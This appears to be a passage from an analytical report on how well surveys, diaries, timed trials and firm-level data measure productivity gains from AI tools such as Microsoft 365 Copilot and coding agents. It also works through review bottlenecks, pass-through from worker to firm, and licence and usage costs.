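From 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure came from a survey towards the end of the trial, and nobody timed any work. The survey asked users to pick a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the answers.

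They also scaled the result up to 13 days a year, which is right if people work about 225 days of seven and a half hours. Those are working days, so the saving is 2.6 working weeks. The government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks* (2025), understated this, apparently because someone read the 13 days as calendar days. The release did use working days for its other headline number, the equivalent of 1,130 people working full-time (20,000 × 13 ÷ 230).

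A larger error has the opposite effect. The notes to the press release describe the 26 minutes as an average across all 20,000 participants, but only 7,115 people answered the survey. Of those, 2 per cent had never used Copilot, whereas Microsoft's usage records showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If that fifth saved nothing, the average drops to about 21 minutes. If everyone who didn't answer the survey saved nothing, it drops to 9 minutes, and the 1,130 people become about 400. On the day of the press release, a minister told MPs that the experiment had used "a robust methodology", according to the UK Parliament record.

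The Government Digital Service, more careful than the ministers, pointed out that users had reported the savings themselves and that it could not tell how they had spent the time saved. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day in a longer trial of the same product with 3,549 staff at the Department for Work and Pensions.

### A closer look in one department

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, gave about 70 per cent of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the department asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary for a week, recording each use of Copilot, how long the task took, and how long it would have taken without the tool. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 per cent, and 82 per cent of the diaries came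 from volunteers.

The diary also asked whether people had used what Copilot produced, and whether they would have done the task at all without it. If either answer was no, analysts replaced the claimed saving with a loss equal to the time spent. For example, generating an image in 15 minutes instead of two hours counted as a saving of an hour and three-quarters, but as a loss of 15 minutes if the image went unused. The corrections cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6, and on brainstorming from 2.1 hours to 0.5. For image generation, an average saving of 1.5 hours became a loss of 0.5 hours.

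The department's savings are about as large as the cross-government ones, although it called them small. Weighting each task by how often it appears in the diaries gives a saving of about 25 minutes per person per working day after the corrections, and more than twice that before them. In Microsoft's records, all licence holders together averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per person per working day, so each action would have to save more than 20 minutes to reach 25 minutes a day. That is believable for the summary of a long meeting but not for an email, where the saving recorded in the diaries is about 12 minutes.

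The department then watched people work, which the cross-government team had not done. Six staff with Copilot and five without did short tasks, and an analyst who didn't know who had used the tool scored the results for accuracy from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
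| PowerPoint slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |

With 11 people, one slow or careless participant could change a whole row. Even so, the results suggest why diaries need checking. Diarists believed that Copilot saved them time on data analysis, but the people observed using it were slower and made more mistakes. Copilot users made the slides nearly eight minutes faster, but a colleague would have had to correct them. Copilot seems to help with summarising reports, where its users were both faster and more accurate.

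The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive, but said that answering this question had not been a key aim and that it had collected little data on it. The finding is therefore weak evidence against a gain, and newspapers or unions that quote it as proof that Copilot failed overstate it.

### Two Australian trials

Australia ran a trial of Copilot across government from January to June 2024. Its aims included measuring output quality and agencies' ability to deliver on their priorities, as well as staff satisfaction. The Treasury waited until it had finished the annual budget, then gave Copilot to 218 of its staff for 14 weeks. The Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) did not measure time saved. The evaluators surveyed staff and their managers and held focus groups.

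The evaluators found the clearest benefits in basic administration, such as taking minutes and finding documents, and no clear evidence of better work outcomes. Many participants and managers were neutral about Copilot's effect on quality. The evaluators calculated that a mid-level official would need to redirect only 13 minutes a week to cover the cost of the licence, but staff used the tool less than expected. Only 22 per cent of final survey respondents had used it at least four times a week.

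The response rates were 59 per cent for participants and 40 per cent for managers, higher than in either British evaluation. The evaluators still expected the answers to be too favourable, because coordinators had noticed that disappointed participants stopped reading messages about the trial. Everyone in the trial had volunteered, and there was no comparison group. The Treasury recommended using objective data in future and running an experiment once the product matures.

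### Developers who felt faster

Unlike these trials, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) could compare what people believed with what had happened. METR researchers recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI, with equal probability.

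Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut the time per task by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists and machine-learning experts outside the study forecast even larger reductions, of 39 and 38 per cent respectively.

The measured times were also self-reported, but developers can tell fairly accurately how long they have just spent on a task. They misjudged how long the same task would have taken under the other condition, and random assignment made that guess unnecessary. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, which suggests they knew their work well in other respects.

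Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reading the results. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions. On the tasks where they could use AI, developers wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a manager who counted lines would have seen a large improvement.

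METR's trial had only sixteen developers, and its 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra time tasks took with AI runs from 2 to 39 per cent. The projects were old and large, averaging over a million lines of code, and the developers already knew them well. Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more on new or unfamiliar software. Suppliers have since replaced the models used in the trial.

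### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

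One developer admitted to not submitting tasks to the trial if they would take 20 hours by hand but AI could finish them in two. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight 10-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 per cent of the time. All ten take 120 hours by hand and 76 with AI, a saving of 37 per cent. If the developer submits only the eight 10-hour tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10 per cent.

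Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules. For all these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are likely too low. The time records were also less reliable for developers who did something else while an AI agent worked, because they struggled to say how long the agent's task had taken.

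In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent said AI tripled their speed and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on which of three questions about value was asked (METR, 2026). About 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees, who knew about its 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Separately, METR (2026) estimated from transcripts that seven staff had completed their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast, and called this a soft upper limit on the real gain.

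The newest design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Like other comparisons between models, the pilot doesn't measure how much AI helps compared with working without it.

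METR has also looked at results for a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

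METR's 2025 result is still good evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but it is a weak guide to how AI affects programmers now.

### Why the guesses go wrong

The British survey had no option for reporting lost time, so a person who lost 20 minutes a day to Copilot would have counted as saving about 2.5 minutes. This matters less than it might seem, because only 17 per cent of respondents noticed no clear saving. Even if all of them had lost 20 minutes a day, the average saving would have fallen from 26 minutes to about 22.

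A more serious problem is that respondents must imagine the day they would have had without the tool. They remember the draft that appeared in seconds more easily than the half-hour they spent correcting it. The survey asked for time saved "by using" Copilot, so respondents could reasonably have left out time spent checking its output. In the Business and Trade diaries, checking took longer than usual in about 30 per cent of cases where people used Copilot for slides or code review, and less time than usual in half of the cases where they used it for emails.

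People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, but was worth only two hours of her time. She might honestly report saving nine hours. The Business and Trade method would record a loss of one hour, because she would not have made the chart without AI. The benefit is about one hour, because the chart was worth two hours and took one. METR thinks this shift towards low-value tasks is why its respondents reported larger gains in speed than in value.

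Short trials also measure people while the tool is still new to them. Microsoft recommends waiting two to three months before analysing Copilot's impact, which is about as long as the British trial lasted. Some users are still excited at that point, and others have given up without learning to use the tool.

The true saving may still be above zero. Office workers in Dillon and colleagues' randomised trial saved 1.4 hours a week on email, or about 17 minutes a day. Surveys usually give higher figures than experiments, but METR notes that most of the experiments tested older models, so it is hard to know how much of the gap is exaggeration.

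### What to count instead

Dividing finished work by paid hours avoids most of the problems with asking people how much time they saved. Paid hours include the time people spend checking drafts, rewriting prompts and waiting, whether or not they remember it. With a proper comparison group, nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool.

The table ranks measures from best to worst for each of three workplaces. Every measure can be gamed, so each needs a second measure that gets worse when people cut corners. The rankings and pairings are suggestions, and an office may have good reasons to change them.

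| Workplace | Measure, best first | How people can game it | Quality measure to pair with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1. Cases or reports finished per paid hour, for the whole team | Pick easy cases, or close them early | Blind marking of a random sample, and the share of cases reopened |
| | 2. Working days from request to final version | Send requests back as "incomplete" to restart the clock | Corrections after the document goes out |
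| | 3. Documents drafted or emails sent | Send more of them | Whether recipients needed them |
| Call centre | 1. Problems resolved per paid hour | Pass difficult callers to another team | Customers who get in touch again within a week, by any route |
| | 2. Average length of a call | Hurry people off the phone | Ratings from a random sample of callers |
| | 3. Share of enquiries a chatbot handles alone | Hide the phone number | Customers who give up, and complaints |
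| Software team | 1. Time to finish tasks listed before anyone knows who will use AI | Hold back tasks, or stop before the work is done | Review by people who don't know whether AI was involved, and faults found in the next three months |
| | 2. Estimated hours the finished code would have taken without AI | Build more than anyone asked for | Share of new features still in use after six months |
| | 3. Pull requests merged | Split one change into several | Changes that colleagues later reverse or rewrite |
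| | 4. Lines of code | Write longer code | None that makes the count useful |

Counting reopened cases alongside settled ones can reverse an apparent gain. Suppose a benefits office settles 100 cases a week and has to reopen 5 per cent of them, leaving 95 properly settled. If an AI tool raises the count to 110 but 14 per cent have to be reopened, the office still properly settles about 95, and staff now have about 15 cases a week to reopen instead of 5.

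Software is the hardest of the three to measure. Shore (2026) argues in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that a team's speed can't be measured objectively, because no two features or bugs are the same size. He defines productivity as the value a team produces divided by the money it spends, so a team can deliver faster without becoming more productive. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree.

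Estimating the size of each change partly avoids this problem. Epoch AI, a research group, asked language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to make each change merged by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less.

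Some offices produce little that can be usefully counted. A policy team may produce one important paper a month, which colleagues rewrite several times before a minister sees it. In such offices, the best option is to time people on set tasks and mark the results blind, as the Department for Business and Trade did, but with more people. If times vary by 40 per cent between workers, about 40 in each group would be enough to detect a saving of 25 per cent. At an hour per session, that is roughly two weeks' work for one evaluator. Asking staff which tasks Copilot helps with most is still an easy way to decide which ones to time.

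## Following the gain from the worker to the firm

A team that finishes more work per paid hour has made a real gain, but its employer may still deliver no more to customers. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain at one level that appears at the next:

pass-through = percentage gain for the firm ÷ percentage gain on the task or for the worker

The surveyors' drafting tool saved enough time to raise output by a third, but the firm sold only 112 reports instead of the 108 it would have sold anyway. That is a 3.7 per cent increase, so the pass-through was about 0.11. Firms lose part of a gain when they run short of customers, and also when work moves from a step that AI has sped up to one that it hasn't.

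### The steps that stay slow

Suppose a software team needs 100 hours to deliver a new feature. It spends 30 of them writing and testing code, and 70 deciding what to build, reviewing, debugging, meeting and writing documentation. If an AI tool makes the coding 1.3 times as fast, the 30 hours become 23 and the feature takes 93 hours, so the team delivers about 7 per cent more features in a year. In general:

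output afterwards ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the time spent on the step and k is how many times as fast it becomes. This is Amdahl's law from computer engineering. The 30 hours are realistic, since *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the development cycle. For shares in that range, the gain is 6 to 9 per cent.

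The last column below assumes that reviewers need 15 hours to check the AI's code, where they used to need 10.

| Coding becomes | Hours of coding per feature | Extra features | Extra features if review takes 5 hours longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 23 | 7% | 2% |
| Twice as fast | 15 | 18% | 11% |
| 10 times as fast | 3 | 37% | 28% |
| Instant | 0 | 43% | 33% |

Even if coding took no time, delivery would rise by only 43 per cent, because the other 70 hours would remain. With the modest speed-up in the first row, seven extra hours of review would cancel the gain.

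The formula assumes that people can move the hours they save to whatever step needs them. In many firms, only senior engineers can review code. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes how review queues then lengthen as code arrives faster, and how faults that reviewers miss come back later as more work.

Review can slow down well before reviewers reach capacity. If changes arrive at random and vary in size, the average time a change spends in review is roughly 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals). If reviewers can handle 125 changes a week and receive 100, a change spends an average of 1/25 of a week in review, or 1.6 working hours. If developers with an AI tool send them 120, the average rises to 1/5 of a week, or a full working day. At 130, the reviewers clear 125 and the backlog grows by five every week. A second tool for developers would then add nothing to the firm's output, but the full gain from a tool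 for reviewers could reach it.

### Coding agents at 718 companies

The largest test of whether gains pass through inside firms comes from Chen and Stratton. Their August 2026 version covers 718 firms, 700,000 workers and about 300 million work events between January 2021 and March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. They combine staff records, code, calendars, AI use and task-tracking tickets, so the researchers could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

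The researchers treated the firms' different adoption dates as a staggered rollout. They argue that the timing was partly accidental, because security checks, legal approval and pilots take much longer at some firms than at others. They analyzed assistants and agents separately.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12%, not distinguishable from zero | +30% |
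| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not distinguishable from zero | +23% |
| Tasks and whole projects completed | Small rise, not distinguishable from zero | Small rise, not distinguishable from zero |

A ticket counts as completed once the code is in use, so the last row measures the output closest to what a firm can sell. For agents, the estimates rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent in completed work. Code rose by 30 per cent, so the pass-through is at most about 0.4.

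The difference appears to arise in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. If engineers simply wrote the same code faster, the amount of code would grow only as fast as the number of finished tasks. A 30 per cent rise in code therefore suggests that much of the extra code was waiting for review, being rewritten, or making each task longer than necessary.

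Counting completed tickets would understate the gain if teams with agents took on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each ticket, and found no evidence that the average predicted time had changed. This check depends on the accuracy of the predictions, and two tickets with similar descriptions could lead to a plain feature and a much better one.

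The result contradicts any supplier who promises 30 per cent more software from 30 per cent more code, but not a more careful forecast. The bottleneck arithmetic predicts a gain of about 7 per cent, which the study does not rule out. BCG's formula counts only the share of work that AI can affect, so it also allows for the 70 slow hours, though not for longer reviews.

A firm could also use its gain to cut costs by delivering the same software with fewer engineers. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in a firm's total staff, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 per cent. After a 7 per cent gain, a firm could deliver the same output with about 7 per cent fewer engineers, and the study could have missed a cut of that size. It is also weak evidence about the agents on sale now, because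 its data end in March 2026 and suppliers have since released stronger models.

Companies' public claims about AI can go further than the research supports, even when they didn't commission the research. Jellyfish announced a preliminary version of the study, with data on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, and asked in the headline where the business impact was. It said that AI was making coding faster and that "code quality doesn't seem to be suffering". The August version, which covered more firms, found the rise in revisions. Jellyfish could still be right about the code that customers receive, because reviewers may be catching the faults. But this took reviewers' time, and a manager who read only the announcement would not have planned for it.

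### Developers who did release more

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, finds a gain in finished software. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matches those who started using AI with similar developers who hadn't. The combined gains from three generations of tools were 180 per cent more commits, 50 per cent more projects worked on and 30 per cent more releases.

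Little of the gain passes through here either, with about a sixth of the gain in commits reaching releases. Quartz (2026) reports that with conversational assistants, the second generation of tools, lines of code rose by 741 per cent and finished releases by 20 per cent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* models software production as a chain of stages and estimates that about 75 per cent of a gain at one stage reaches the next. Over four stages, a 10 per cent gain shrinks to about 3 per cent.

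The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks. Chen and Stratton count a firm as an adopter even if most of its engineers don't use the tool, and they think this explains why their effects on code are at the low end of those found in other research. If 40 per cent of the engineers in an adopting firm used agents, and each completed 30 per cent more work, the firm's total would rise by 12 per cent, just inside the limit.

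Other differences also push up the larger number. As with Microsoft's engineers, some of these developers may have taken up AI because a busy project was starting. They can also publish a small program of their own without the approval that a company's code usually needs. Developers with an AI agent may also publish more often but put less in each release. Chen and Stratton's design is better for forecasting gains at firms, but its result is an average over users and non-users. A firm that gets most of its engineers to use agents, and finds people to review their code, could do better than that average.

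Pass-through is a smaller problem where the AI's work reaches the customer directly. In the online retailer's experiments described earlier, the chatbot answered shoppers without a colleague approving each reply, and the retailer measured the result in sales. Few office jobs are like that. A civil servant's summary, for example, has an effect only after somebody reads it and makes a decision.

### Time saved in Denmark, and where it went

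Another way to look for the gain is to check pay and working hours, because someone who produces more might earn more or go home earlier. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful, including teachers, software developers, accountants and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of their pay and hours, so those figures did not depend on workers' memories.

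Workers who used chatbots earned more than those who didn't, by about 9 per cent where the employer encouraged use and 4 per cent where it didn't. The whole difference existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. When the researchers compared changes in earnings and hours since then, they found no effect on either, and could rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day and of those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

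An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3 per cent of working time and ruled out effects on pay larger than 1 per cent. If the 3 per cent is right, the newer, wider limit means that at most two-thirds of the saving reached workers' pay, and the best estimate is that none did.

Most of the saved time seems to have gone into more work. Eighty-five per cent of users said they spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent took longer breaks. Some of those tasks exist only because of AI. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17 per cent of users had taken on new tasks. Of the new AI-related work, 35 per cent was checking quality and dealing with ethics or compliance, and 26 per cent was installing the tools and fitting them into existing routines. Chatbots also created new work for 10 per cent of the teachers who had never used one, mostly monitoring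 and responding to pupils' use. A trial that measured only the time saved by users would miss this extra work.

In the Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard could not see whether employers' sales or profits rose, because the company accounts they used ended in 2022. Employers could still have gained, for example by getting 3 per cent more work from the same staff at the same pay. Staff numbers and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, so those workplaces are unlikely to have gained by cutting jobs. The study also ends in December 2024, before agents were widely available.

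Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people. But people often change occupation for higher pay, so the proper comparison would be with non-users who also switched.

The 9 per cent pay difference is a reason for caution about studies that link AI use to productivity. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, written by Colajanni for the European association of chambers of commerce, finds that labour productivity is higher where more firms have adopted AI, with the strongest links for image recognition and process automation. Its *fixed-effects* regression removes constant differences like the Danish pay gap but, like difference-in-differences, can't remove differences in the pace of change, such as faster replacement of old equipment in some countries. The study has nothing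 like the staggered start dates in the software data to help separate those differences from the effect of AI.

### What executives have seen and what they expect

Between November 2025 and January 2026, central banks and universities asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions about AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but 89 per cent of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. More than 90 per cent said it had not affected the number of people they employed.

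The 89 per cent probably includes firms that don't use AI. If none of those reported an effect, about 16 per cent of the firms that do use it reported one (11 ÷ 69), which is still a small minority. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and many of their firms may have used it just as lightly.

The same people expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, and by 2.25 per cent in the United States. They expected output to rise by 0.8 per cent and employment to fall by 0.7 per cent, so nearly half of the forecast gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees surveyed in the United States expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

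The average forecast of 1.4 per cent is modest beside most promoters' headline figures and close to the 1.1 per cent that the worked example of BCG's method gives for 2029. The main reason for asking executives is that they know their own firms, but a finance director can't easily tell a 1 per cent gain from an ordinary good year. If AI had raised sales per employee by that much, many would honestly have reported no effect. Repeating the survey is also a poor way to check the forecast, because in 2029 the same executives may be no better able to detect a 1.4 per cent gain than they are now.

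In the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 80 per cent of respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity, but only roughly 16 per cent reported that it had reduced their organisation's workforce. A year earlier, 32 per cent had expected a reduction within 12 months. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39 per cent. If this forecast is too high by the same proportion, about 20 per cent will report cuts in 2027.

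Consultants to employers describe the same gap between people and firms. Brian Elliott told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that individuals report gains while their companies see hardly any results, and that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it. Peck also quotes the economist Torsten Slok, who says that AI has produced "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside technology, citing flat revenue per worker at large firms other than the seven biggest technology companies. But this is only a before-and-after comparison, so it doesn't show what revenue per worker would have been without AI.

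### More British firms, smaller share reporting a gain

The British government asks firms about AI and productivity every year, in a telephone survey that covers most of the private sector. The first wave, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* (2026), covered 3,500 businesses in early 2025, and 16 per cent were using AI. The second wave, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), covered 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled to 32 per cent, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*. Between the waves, the share of firms using AI that said their employees had become more productive fell from 56 to 50 per cent.

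The fall could mean that the early gains are fading, or only that new users have gained less so far. If every firm that used AI in 2025 still did so in 2026, there are as many new users as established ones. In that case, if 56 per cent of established users still report gains, 44 per cent of new users would have to report them for the average to be 50 per cent.

That figure is believable. In 2025, only 34 per cent of firms planning to adopt AI felt ready to do so, while 54 per cent of those already using it felt ready to expand. Early users were also concentrated in information and communication, where 43 per cent of firms had adopted AI, and later adopters are more likely to be businesses with less use for it. But the arithmetic is equally consistent with newcomers reporting gains at 56 per cent and established users having dropped to 44 per cent. A table of the 2026 answers by year of adoption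 would distinguish between the two explanations.

Chance may account for part of the fall. The first wave included about 645 firms that had adopted AI, and the second probably had around 1,100. With samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, and weighting the sample to make it representative increases it further. The 6-point drop probably reflects a real fall, but the true fall could easily be only 2 or 3 points.

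The total benefit can grow even when the average falls. In 2025, 16 per cent of firms had adopted AI and 56 per cent of those reported a gain, or 9 per cent of all firms. In 2026, 32 per cent had adopted it and 50 per cent of those reported a gain, or 16 per cent of all firms. Someone checking a national forecast should use the share of all firms, because BCG's formula multiplies the gain by the number of adopters.

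The wording of the question affected the answers more than the year did. When DSIT asked in 2025 what effects AI had had, 75 per cent of users said it had improved the productivity of their workforce. When the same firms were asked separately in the same interview whether employees' overall productivity had changed, 56 per cent said it had risen. That 19-point gap is three times the fall between 2025 and 2026.

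Of the firms using AI in 2025, 56 per cent reported more productive employees, but only 12 per cent had seen their revenue rise since they adopted it, and 77 per cent had seen no change. Therefore, at most about one in five of the firms reporting more productive employees had higher revenue. The 12 per cent is close to the 11 per cent of executives in the four-country survey who did not answer "no effect" when asked about sales per employee.

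Revenue is a hard test after a year or so, because a firm may use AI to improve its service or cut its costs without selling more, and some firms would have grown anyway. The person interviewed at each firm was also whoever looked after technology. That person may know more about the software than the accounts, and may not know which staff use their own chatbots. The survey is a good record of how many firms have adopted AI and how they feel about it. Finding out whether they produce more would require comparing the same firms' sales and payroll over several years with those of similar firms that adopted later.

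## Subtracting costs and gains taken from others

A firm that sells more with AI has still paid for the software and for the hours its staff spent learning it, and it may have taken the extra sales from a competitor. Forecasts often leave out both the costs and the competitor's losses. *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026) summarises a review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. The review found that estimates of AI's effect on public-sector productivity rarely include what the technology costs over its lifetime.

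### What belongs on the bill

| Cost | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Licences and computing | Invoices for the whole contract, including unused licences and charges that depend on use |
| Integration | Time sheets of IT, legal and security staff, plus contractors' bills |
| Training | Hours of training × hourly staff cost, including people who then never use the tool |
| Checking | Timed samples, or software logs of the gap between the AI's draft and the version someone saves |
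| Correcting errors | Hours that any team spends on reopened cases and complaints, plus compensation |
| Lost quality | Blind marking of work from before and after, and from teams without the tool |
| Staff turnover | Difference in leaving rates between teams with and without the tool × the cost of replacing someone |

An evaluator who divides finished work by paid hours has already counted the time spent on checking and most corrections, because staff do both in paid time. Subtracting that time separately would count it twice. An evaluator who starts from a survey of minutes saved has to subtract it.

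Training can cost more than it seems to because some of the staff trained may not use the tool regularly. In the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, said the council had trained 1,100 staff to use its AI transcription tool and about 300 used it regularly. If the training took two hours and an hour of staff time costs £30, the council spent £66,000, or £220 for each regular user.

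### The break-even share

Civil servants in the cross-government trial said Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. Over 220 working days that is 95 hours, worth £2,860 at £30 an hour. Microsoft's *Improve productivity, efficiency, and security* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot at £23.10 per user per month before VAT, or £277 a year. Four hours of training, valued at the same hourly rate, would bring the first-year cost to about £400.

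break-even share = full cost per user ÷ value of the time saved = £400 ÷ £2,860 = 14%

The employer breaks even if staff turn 14 per cent of the saved time into useful output, or 10 per cent if the licence is its only cost. If everyone who skipped the survey saved no time, the average saving falls to 9 minutes a day, worth £990 a year, and staff would have to turn 40 per cent of it into useful output for the employer to break even.

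At British prices, with staff time valued at £30 an hour, the licence alone costs as much as about 13 minutes of work a week, the same figure the Australian Treasury's evaluators calculated for their own staff. One Australian official reported that Copilot cut a review of three suppliers' quotes from six or seven hours to less than one. The time saved on that task would cover the cost of the official's licence for about half a year. The Australian Treasury left training out of the 13 minutes but recommended counting it in any future rollout. Of the 49 managers who answered its questions, 80 per cent saw no effect on the timeliness of their team's work.

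Suppliers make break-even claims too. Microsoft cites a study it commissioned from Forrester Consulting, which projects savings of at least eight hours per user per month and a return of at least 100 per cent over three years. Eight hours a month is 96 hours a year, almost exactly the saving civil servants reported, and is worth £2,880 at £30 an hour. A return of 100 per cent means benefits are twice the costs. If the return is close to that minimum, either the full cost is about £1,440 a year, five times the licence price, or Forrester counted only part of the saved time as a benefit. Either possibility is a reason to distrust a calculation that counts all the saved time as a benefit and only the licence price as a cost.

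### When the bill grows with use

A fixed licence fee makes the cost easy to calculate, but suppliers increasingly charge for what people do with the software. Microsoft's *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization* explains that the licence covers everyday help such as chat and drafting, while customers pay by use for more advanced tools that work on their own. A department that budgets £277 per person will therefore underestimate the cost if its staff start to hand whole tasks to these tools. Introductory discounts cause a smaller error. Microsoft is selling a small-business version for $18 a month instead of $21 until the end of 2026, but the discount lasts only for the first year of a subscription.

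The AI bills for software engineers are already much larger. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Uber capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month after one of its executives said the productivity gains were not clear enough to justify the cost. It also cites research by the payments company Ramp, which found that the heaviest-using firms spent about $7,500 per employee per month.

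Suppose an engineer costs her employer $200,000 a year. Spending at Uber's cap adds $18,000, so she must produce 9 per cent more to cover it. At $7,500 a month, she must produce 45 per cent more. The study of 718 firms ruled out a rise of more than 12 per cent in completed work after firms adopted agents. On that evidence, the first level of spending could pay for itself, but the second could not. Newer models may do better, and Ramp's figure may include computing that firms use in products they sell. An evaluator should separate that spending from spending on employees' own use before dividing by the number of staff.

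### A sale taken from a rival

*Additionality* is the share of a gain that would not have happened anyway. *Displacement* is the share that somebody else lost. A good comparison group accounts for additionality but can increase the error from displacement. Suppose a surveying firm with an AI tool goes from 100 reports a week to 104 by winning four customers from its only rival, which drops from 100 to 96. An evaluator who uses the rival as the comparison will report a gain of 8, although the firm gained only 4 and the two firms together gained nothing.

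Road evaluators face the same question when traffic grows on a new road. Highways England found that on 76 per cent of 71 schemes, the growth came from the general rise in traffic or from drivers switching routes. Evaluators saw signs of new journeys on the other 24 per cent, whereas planners had expected them on 41 per cent. Drivers who switch still save time, so a road can be worth building even if nobody makes an extra journey. A shopper who switches shops also gains something, such as a quicker answer to a question, but the benefit is usually much smaller than the value of the sale.

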